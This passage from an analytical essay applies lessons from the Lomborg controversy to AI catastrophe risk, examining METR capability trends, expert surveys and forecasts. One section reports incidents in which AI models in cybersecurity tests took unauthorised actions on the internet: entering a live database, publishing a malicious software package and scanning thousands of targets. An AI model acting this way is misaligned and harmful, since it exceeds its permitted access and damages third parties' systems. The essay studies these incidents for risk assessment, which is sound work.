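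Lomborg answered with his example of London's air, crediting technology more than laws for the improvement. In the *Scientific American* reply he added that the air was now cleaner than at any time since 1585. Grubb, whom FitzRoy and Smith quote, called this denial of the laws' effect "at best, inexcusable ignorance". Britain passed its Clean Air Act in 1956, and Grubb thought the dramatic effect from 1957 onwards was obvious in Lomborg's own graph. The *Prospect* essayist, who had lived in Glasgow before the Clean Air Acts, said Lomborg's belief rested on a single study. Rennie added that campaigners can also succeed without a law, by making customers and companies want cleaner products. If so, the alarm may deserve some credit even where technology cleaned the air.

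The long decline in London's air pollution before 1956 shows the Act cannot have been the only cause, and the fall afterwards suggests it was one of them. Settling how much the Act mattered would require an estimate of how dirty the air would have been in, say, 1970 without it, and nobody in this exchange produced one. Similar cities with no such law might have provided that estimate.

Lovejoy's objection is also open to abuse, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the disaster. To make that claim credible, they need to show that people acted on the warning and that this prevented the disaster. A forecast can also fail both because it was exaggerated and because people acted. Bongaarts, who was more careful here than most of the critics, admitted that environmentalists who predicted widespread famine had overstated their case, and he also credited investment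 in new crops with reducing hunger.

### Assumptions that do not fit together

The *Prospect* essayist made the most damaging economic criticism, which was that Lomborg relied on conflicting population forecasts. Lomborg expected solar and wind power to start displacing fossil fuels by about 2040 without much help from governments, limiting warming to 2–3°C. The IPCC scenario he used for this also assumed that the world's population would fall to 7 billion by 2100, but his own chapter on population used the UN's forecast of 10.4 billion.

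Lomborg also claimed that the Kyoto Protocol would cost rich countries 2% of their GDP by 2050 and 4% by 2100. But if companies were going to give up fossil fuels after 2040 anyway, a limit on fossil fuels would cost them little after that date, so Kyoto could hardly have been both unnecessary and very expensive late in the century.

Lomborg's estimate that Kyoto would delay warming by only six years also assumed that the treaty's limits, which ran to 2012, would be extended as the world's only climate policy for another nine decades. Schneider called that a policy "nobody has seriously proposed". The essayist expected the treaty's main effect to come from higher fuel prices, which would speed up the technologies Lomborg was counting on. Lomborg replied that he had judged the deal on offer and that stricter steps would be a worse bargain. Rennie compared this to refusing to start a war until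 the cost of every later campaign is known. Lomborg is still partly right, because supporters who count the benefits of later steps must also count their costs.

The essayist also converted the treaty's cost into a delay, since Lomborg had given its benefit in years of delay but its cost in dollars. The cost to rich countries up to 2050 is a delay of about ten months, so they would be as rich in November 2050 as they would otherwise have been in January. The two delays aren't comparable in value, but a reader who sees only the dollars will get a very different impression of the same policy.

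### What the Danish committees decided

In early 2002, Pimm and Harvey, along with a Danish biologist and two other complainants, accused Lomborg of scientific dishonesty before a Danish government body set up to hear such cases. Many people misremember the ruling as a conviction or as a scientific assessment of the book.

The Danish Committees on Scientific Dishonesty could find dishonesty only if someone had falsified or distorted a scientific message (the objective condition) and had done so deliberately or through gross negligence (the subjective condition). Their *Decision regarding complaints against Bjørn Lomborg* (2003), dated 7 January, ruled that his book met the objective condition because of its "systematically biased representation". The committees found insufficient grounds for the subjective condition, partly because Lomborg had covered so many subjects without special expertise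 in them. They therefore did not find him guilty of dishonesty, but they called the publication "clearly contrary to the standards of good scientific practice".

The members could not agree whether the book was science, so their finding of objective dishonesty applied only if it was. They also said it was not their job to decide who was right in a scientific dispute. They considered appointing new experts but instead relied largely on the reviews in *Scientific American*, which Pimm and Harvey had also used in their complaint. Citing both the reviews and the ruling against Lomborg therefore mostly repeats the same criticism.

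Lomborg objected in *Bjørn Lomborg Comments on the Ruling From the DCSD* (2003) that the committees had ruled without taking a position on the content of the complaints. *The Economist* called the ruling "incompetent and shameful" in a passage reprinted by *National Review*.

On 17 December 2003 the Danish science ministry overturned the committees' finding against Lomborg and sent the case back. It criticised the committees for not documenting where he had been biased and for giving no argument for their finding. According to the US Office of Research Integrity's *Danish Committee Closes Controversial Case* (2004), the ministry also found that the committees might have wrongly applied the standards of health science to social science, and that they had published their finding before Lomborg could comment on it. The ministry did not assess the book's scientific merit.

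In March 2004 the committees decided not to reopen the case. In a press release that appears in Reason's *Case Against Scientifically Honest Bjorn Lomborg Dismissed* (2004), Lomborg said that they had been unable to find "a single point of criticism that withstands further investigation". But the ministry had thrown out a badly argued verdict, and the committees had declined to try again. Neither decision refuted the scientific criticisms.

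### How much of the criticism was about facts

Schoenbrod and Wilson sorted the criticisms in *Scientific American*, *Nature* and *Science* into personal attacks, alleged factual errors, attacks on claims that serious scientists no longer made, and complaints about how Lomborg framed the facts. They counted eleven specific allegations of factual error in *Scientific American* and thought only two were right. Lomborg had written "catalyzing" where he meant "electrolyzing", and had confused nuclear power's share of electricity with its share of all energy.

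The count is useful evidence against the claim that the book is full of invented numbers. It is a weak defence of the book's conclusions, because Schoenbrod and Wilson classify the missing range for climate damage as framing. A cost-benefit analysis with no false statements can still give the wrong answer if its author leaves out half of the uncertainty. Rennie made the same distinction when he wrote that the dispute was about whether Lomborg's arguments were correct, not whether his statements were.

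Some of the reaction was plainly political. In their *Nature* review, Pimm and Harvey likened Lomborg to people who deny that the Nazis singled out Jews for extermination. Some prominent scientists threatened to boycott his publisher, Cambridge University Press, unless it dropped the book. *The Economist* described the pieces in *Scientific American* as "strong on contempt and sneering, but weak on substance". The charge of contempt is fair, but Holdren's criticism of the 0.64 cents figure had substance.

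The University of Colorado's *Debate over "The Skeptical Environmentalist" by Bjørn Lomborg* lists a 2004 special issue of a journal on what the affair revealed about scientists in politics, which includes Roger Pielke Jr.'s "When scientists politicize science". Both sides mixed science with politics. Lomborg presented a case against Kyoto as a measurement of "the real state of the world", and several critics presented their support for the treaty as a defence of science. Expertise in statistics and ecology isn't enough to decide whether a loss of 0.7% of species justifies a given expense, because the answer also depends on values.

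### Seven tests for an estimate

Each of the main criticisms can also be used to test other people's estimates, including those of Lomborg's critics. Suppose the government of a country of 100 million people is considering a $10 billion programme to examine powerful AI systems before companies release them. If each life is valued at $10 million, the death of everyone would be a loss of $1,000 trillion, so the programme would break even if it lowered the probability of that outcome by 1 in 100,000. Ada, who is alarmed about AI, writes a memo in favour of the programme, and Bruno, a sceptic, writes one against it. Both are clever and both cheat, mostly without noticing. A memo that fails a test gives no good reason to agree with it, though its conclusion about the programme may still be right.

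1. Give ranges for both costs and benefits. Ada offers a range for the fall in risk but a single cost of $10 billion, and leaves out the delay to useful products, which might raise the total to $100 billion. Bruno gives the full range for the cost and then a single figure for the fall in risk, 1 in a million, which makes the benefit $1 billion. If he admitted that the fall could be anything from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000, the benefit would run from $100 million to $100 billion, and he could no longer be sure that the programme fails.

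2. Answer the best opposing source, and quote it in context. Ada refutes an executive who once joked on a podcast that AI couldn't hurt a fly. Bruno refutes a blogger who predicted the end of the world for last March. Each of them has ignored careful work by the other side.

3. Look at the tails as well as the average. Bruno shows that AI products injure very few people in an average year, which would be equally true the year before a disaster. Ada reports that ten experts put the risk at 9% on average. Nine of them said 0.1% and one said 90%, so nearly all of her figure comes from one person. That person may be right, but the reader needs to know.

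4. Ask which losses are permanent. Bruno proposes to release the systems and fix any problems later, although nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Ada describes a pause as a harmless precaution that the government can end at any time. But if the pause delays a medicine, the patients who die in the meantime are a permanent loss too.

5. Label guesses as guesses. Ada prints her average as 9.09%, in the same table as the measured death rate from road accidents. Bruno calls the risk "negligible" and gives no number, so nobody can ever show that he was wrong. Both should state the outcome and the period they mean, who made the judgement and on what evidence.

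6. Find out what caused past improvement. Bruno points out that dangerous answers from chatbots have fallen by 80% in three years, and concludes that the problem is solving itself. He doesn't mention that the companies hired large safety teams during those years. Ada credits the whole fall to campaigners like herself, though it began before the campaign and was just as steep in countries that had none.

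7. Use the same assumptions throughout. When Bruno estimates the danger, he assumes that AI will remain a modest office tool, but when he prices a delay, he assumes that it would have doubled economic growth. Ada assumes an AI clever enough to defeat every army on earth, and then counts nothing for the diseases that such a system might cure if it stayed under control.

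## What trend data and incident records show about AI risk

Lomborg's long official series recorded the harms people feared. For AI catastrophe, the nearest substitute is data from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, which tracks what the models can do rather than the harm they cause. METR measures ability by a model's time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the best public model had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

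### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years of experience on average. The AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. Until November 2026 there were about 230 tasks, which took people anything from one second to more than 20 hours. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

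chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1 should succeed at 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and the human testers start with no knowledge of the project. The fair comparison is therefore with a freelancer on the first day of a job, and an 8-hour horizon does not mean that the model can do any employee's daily work.

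### How far to trust the curve

Horizon estimates for individual models are rough. METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, but just over 7 when METR excluded the few tasks that are publicly available online. Better performance on short tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, it fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing failures on easy tasks makes the fitted curve steeper, so it extends less far into the long tasks.

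The growth rate is much more robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026) on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human times. A systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 stayed at about seven months.

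The newer figure of 3.6 months therefore implies a large acceleration. Growth from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months is one doubling every 4.2 months, although METR measured the two times on different sets of tasks. The research group Epoch AI also found acceleration, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Most of METR's longer tasks have only estimated human completion times, and if those estimates are too long, some of the acceleration isn't real.

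A tenfold increase in task length can also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. All the growth in time horizons since March 2025 has been in the harder range, which makes it more impressive.

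A more serious concern is that the curve may not describe ordinary work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Its November tests also included work that calls for judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

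OpenAI has published figures from its own staff's work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours, and fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. That suggests a horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's research, far below 27 hours. The gap looks even wider in Naam (2026), *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which requires 80% success. At that threshold, an extrapolation of METR's curve gave 26.7 hours for September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must therefore have been about 12 minutes.

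Naam's ratio is less reliable because he reconstructed the 26.7 hours from a different index of ability instead of using METR's measurements. The 80% standard is also strict for real work. If more than a fifth of the requests are impossible or too vague for anyone to fulfil, no system can reach 80% at any task length. But the gap is still large at 50%, and people who use METR's curve to predict when AI will do a researcher's job have to explain it.

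The most alarming evidence about the speed of AI progress is the hardest to check. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The public has no source of data on the inside of AI companies comparable to the UN yearbook that Lomborg and Lester Brown both trusted.

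### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

Incident records come closer to measuring harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into computer systems on their own, and two days later Anthropic began to check its own hacking tests. It found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 runs, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the test environment had left them connected.

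The harm was real but small. Alspach (2026) writes in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that one model got into an organisation's live database, another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

In August, while collecting transcripts to show METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

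Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million. The two fractions describe nearly the same events, and a writer can choose between them just as Lomborg chose between 0.7% of species and 1,500 times the natural rate. The useful figure would be the share of break-ins among runs in which a model had a live connection and a task that gave it a reason to attack something. That share must be higher than either fraction, because most of the transcripts offered no such opportunity.

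On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in a test where the institute had connected it on purpose, so a faulty test environment does not explain every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

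These disclosures cluster between July and September, with none in June, but their timing mainly reflects when companies started looking. One incident happened in January, and Anthropic looked for it only after a competitor had disclosed its own. A company that never searches its records would appear to have no incidents.

Public collections of incidents have a similar bias. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents rely largely on news reports. Their totals can rise because AI does more harm, more people use it, or journalists take more interest in it. They are also likely to miss incidents that never become known outside a company. Dividing the totals by the amount of AI use would correct for growth in use, but not for changes in journalists' interest or for missing incidents.

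The share of people who are starving, which Lomborg used, measures harm directly, so a fall in it is good news whatever caused it. Even a perfect count of break-ins would not measure harm in this way, because a break-in during a test is a near miss at most. Airline safety experts can learn from near misses because there have also been crashes, which show how often near misses turn into crashes. There is no such ratio for AI catastrophe, so four incidents could be steps towards disaster or lessons learned with little harm.

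### Ten years without a catastrophe

Someone might answer that the absence of any catastrophe is itself a long record, and a reassuring one. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is the same every year, p, and that the years are independent. The chance of ten clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^10. Statisticians commonly rule out values of p that would make the actual record less than 5% likely, and the largest value that survives is

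p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with a risk of up to about 26% a year. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take almost 300 such years. The bound also depends on the starting date. Counting the four years since the release of ChatGPT gives 53%, and counting the seventy since the 1956 workshop that named artificial intelligence gives about 4%. The 4% bound is much lower, but it relies on years like 1956, when nobody feared that the computers of the time would take over the world.

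These bounds show only what the record does not rule out, not that the risk is anywhere near 26%. The record does count slightly against high estimates. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a 35% chance of happening if the yearly risk were 10%, and a 99% chance if it were 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking these two risks equally likely should, after ten such years, be only about 74% confident in the lower one.

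Past records are also limited as evidence about the risk of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. If a thousand planets each ran a 50% risk of extinction, about five hundred would survive, and historians on all of those would find no extinction in their records. Survival is still weak evidence that the risk is low, because survivors are more common where it is low. The problem doesn't apply to disasters that would leave witnesses, such as one that killed a tenth of humanity.

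The argument's weakest assumption is that the risk is constant. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon grows about tenfold in a year, so the systems of 2026 can hardly be treated as samples from the same population as those of 2020. The village below the dam would be in the same position if the reservoir had been nearly empty for thirty years and was now filling up. Its thirty years without a flood would be good evidence only about the risk from a nearly empty reservoir.

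### From a steep curve to a disaster

People alarmed about AI can make the opposite mistake of treating METR's curve as a measure of danger. A model able to do 27 hours of programming could do harm, but for a catastrophe, the model or someone using it would also have to attempt something terrible, the attempt would have to get past every defence, and the damage would have to last. The curve doesn't measure the probability of any of these. Lomborg's complaint against Lester Brown applies here, since nobody has established whether there is a horizon at which people would lose control of AI, or what it would be.

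Reliability matters at least as much as the length of the tasks. If a plan has twenty steps that must all work the first time, a model that succeeds at half of such steps would complete the plan about once in a million attempts. At 80% per step it would succeed about once in 87 attempts, and at 99% about four times in five. Low odds are only limited reassurance, because many copies of a model can try at once and a failed step can sometimes be repeated. But the example shows that a 50% horizon is a poor measure of the danger. METR says it would need far more tasks to measure a 99% horizon, around 300 very different ones for each range of lengths.

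Even AI ability is hard to extrapolate. METR's list of limitations mentions a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In that model, changing one assumption about how much harder or easier each further doubling becomes can move the arrival of an AI that fully automates coding from 2028 to 2050. After METR's report on Anthropic, the group's forecasters all came to expect that an AI better than the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. If they are right, there is much less time to prepare, but a forecast of when an ability will arrive does not measure the probability of disaster.

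### If AI spreads like electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that people will have plenty of time to learn to control AI. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, which leaves room for it to be important. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect the major economic and social effects to take decades. They also expect controlling AI systems to become a growing share of human work.

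They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. They oppose drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence, because they think such measures would make matters worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

Some of the 2026 evidence supports them. The gap between METR's tasks and the work inside OpenAI is what one would expect if models' ability on tests slowly turns into useful work. Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI also concedes in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as the amount of code and the number of experiments, because research has many bottlenecks. People at the company still set the priorities.

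AI companies, however, have adopted AI quickly. The same report describes researchers using coding agents all day, often several at once. If METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up the invention of better AI, and that can continue even if hospitals and schools take decades to adopt it. Slow adoption is more certain to limit AI's benefits than its danger. The models that broke into outside systems did so from a test environment, before any bank or power company had adopted them.

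The incidents give mixed evidence on whether defences adapt. Anthropic announced changes to its security and training within about a month of its first disclosure, and the damage had been small enough to learn from. But the January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, long enough for time horizons to grow almost fourfold at the current rate.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. They do offer predictions that others can use to judge whether AI is behaving normally, whereas Bruno offered none when he called the risk "negligible". Because a median outcome doesn't rule out a large risk of something much worse, someone could accept their whole account as the most likely future, still put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and find that a programme that removed a small part of that 5% was worth its cost.

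## Surveys and forecasts of the probability of AI catastrophe

The best-known source for a figure like 5% is a survey of AI researchers. In October 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts emailed 18,459 authors who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and offered them $50 each to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2,778 replies.

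All of them rated the long-run effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most also answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
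| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| High-level machine intelligence, once it exists, turns out extremely badly (for example, human extinction) | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

These answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in general. Yet respondents gave higher figures for loss of control in both 2022 and 2023. They were randomly assigned to questions, so the wording is the obvious explanation. The 100-year limit made little difference, perhaps because respondents placed nearly all the risk within those 100 years or ignored the limit.

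The answer format mattered more. Respondents who had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes gave the worst a mean of 9%, compared with 14% to 19% when the question mentioned only extinction or disempowerment. This is odd because the first question also required them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should raise the estimated risk.

The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The median describes a typical respondent, but a government that trusted all respondents equally would have to use the mean in its expected-value calculation.

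Grace and colleagues write in their abstract that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave "at least" a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, but elsewhere they write "greater than". A later survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), repeats the finding as "roughly 40%" of respondents giving a chance above 10%. The difference matters because many people probably answered exactly 10%, so the share above 10% could be a good deal smaller than the share at or above it.

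### Who chose to answer

Only 15% of the researchers replied, so the results could be biased. On the most general extinction question, 47% of those who answered gave a probability of at least 10%. Among everyone contacted, that share could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, to 92%, if all of them would have.

The survey shows no sign of severe selection bias. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the journal version, published in October 2025, that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. Only about 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social impact of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners can't have made up much of the sample. People who had thought more about the risks did give higher estimates, though the direction of causation is unclear. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which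 also fund work on AI risk, funded the survey. By Lomborg's reasoning, that is a reason to look for errors, but the design is fairly sound. The researchers registered their analysis in advance, kept the invitation vague and published the anonymised answers.

Estimates were very different in a truly self-selected group, the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for the answers they gave to almost the same question before the event began.

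The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI changed enormously in between. It seems more likely that respondents use 5% to mean "improbable, but I wouldn't ignore it" than that nothing in those seven years affected the danger. Wording can also change such answers much more than it did in these surveys. Grace and colleagues cite research in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when they had first seen the odds of some other unlikely events.

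### Superforecasters and AI experts in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, sought more careful answers through a tournament it ran with 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly short-term ones about politics and economics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

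| Disaster caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and extinction by 2030 two hundred times as likely. Neither group's estimates covered a world in which AI rules over a large and powerless human population, so both groups were estimating something narrower than the AI researchers were in 2023.

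Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to reward anyone, so the institute rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. The top fifth of superforecasters at this task put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. The superforecasters' advantage at the task came from predicting each other. They are a small circle who often discuss forecasts together, so their advantage may reflect little more than how well they know each other, rather than foresight.

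Part of the disagreement was about whether very capable AI would arrive at all. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can replace human labour across the board, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

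The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The figures measure how far apart informed people can be, but not what experts in general believe, because the institute chose the participants for their opinions.

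The superforecasters still considered AI risk worth spending on, despite their low estimates of its probability. In the 2022 tournament, both they and the experts gave AI the largest share when asked to divide an extra $10,000 among ways of avoiding existential risks. But the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk than to AI when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing.

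### The expert panel of 2026

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, which answers new questions every month or so. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June 2026. The median expert estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. If AI remained only a capable assistant, the estimates were 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it came to match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the estimates were 1%, 5% and 10% by the same years.

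These figures are conditional, so an overall estimate also requires a probability of fast progress. The overall estimate is 6% by 2100 if the two cases are equally likely, and 3.6% if fast progress has a 20% chance.

The panel's early results show how easily such numbers can be misreported. In one question, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of panellists would later judge that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. The two can differ, because a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect 20% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers pointed out the mistake.

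### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

No one can yet score a forecast of extinction, but many forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions from 2022 had answers. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across four such AI results, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

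The results on the other questions don't justify putting more trust in the experts' higher estimate of extinction risk. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and they were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. Most importantly, a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimate of long-run risk, so selecting the best forecasters doesn't favor a high or a low estimate of extinction risk.

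Experts disagreed widely about when AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems. The combined forecast of AI researchers who answered in 2023 gave a 50% chance that AI could solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on the institute's panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Answers this far apart can't all be close to the truth, as Grace and colleagues remark of their own survey.

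According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AI progress nearly reached another of the panel's year-end forecasts in less than three weeks. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours.

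Forecasters have not always underestimated AI. In 2016, AI researchers estimated how soon AI would be able to do 18 tasks, and respondents in the later surveys expected 15 of them to take longer. People who are alarmed about AI have also been fairly good at predicting its test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes 421 forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to something like extinction. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five tests of AI ability, too high on one, and too low on the other two (by 20 percentage points on the hacking test). They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the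 country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

A rough calculation from the panel's spring 2026 answers suggests that even a large change in the expected date of AGI would not quite double the estimated chance of extinction. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a 75% chance that, if so, this would happen by 2065, which together imply a 60% chance by 2065. In 2022 the AI experts had put the chance of extinction at 6% if AGI came by 2070, and 60% of 6% is 3.6%, compared with the 2% that the same experts gave without that assumption. The result is approximate because the two surveys used different definitions of AGI and asked different people, and because some risk would remain without AGI. But the two sides in the group of 22 were more than a hundredfold apart, far more than a change in timing would explain, so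 most of their dispute must be about what powerful AI would do and whether people could stop it.

### Percentages from individuals

In September 2026 Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly supported him. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger on the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade".

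This statement is good by the standards of such forecasts because it names the outcome and the period, and Hubinger labelled it as a personal opinion. Its weakness is that "more than 10%" covers everything from 11% to near certainty.

Other well-known estimates are vaguer. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, considers it effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives both positions without specifying a time period. "Effectively zero" could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. A programme that must reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000 to break even could do so in the first case but not in the second, where the total risk is smaller than the required reduction.

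*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, puts p(doom) at 50%. It takes the figure from a list on Wikipedia rather than from Hinton directly. The paper introduces the list as estimates of the probability of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but its footnote defines p(doom) as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes", which is broader.

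Unlike survey answers, individual estimates reach the public mainly through the news. A researcher who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% seldom makes the news by saying so, and lists of prominent people's estimates therefore favour both extremes. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), one critic complains that such people are "just giving you their gut feeling." The same criticism applies to nearly all the figures in this debate, including the low ones.

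Nor are the estimates independent. AI researchers read the same papers, and colleagues at one company hear the same arguments over lunch. Statisticians can express the effect of this as the number of fully independent opinions that would be worth as much as n related ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors. If it is only 0.1, then 2,778 respondents provide about as much information as ten independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but if it is substantial, a larger survey gives a better measure of what researchers believe but not of the danger.

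### The same ten years

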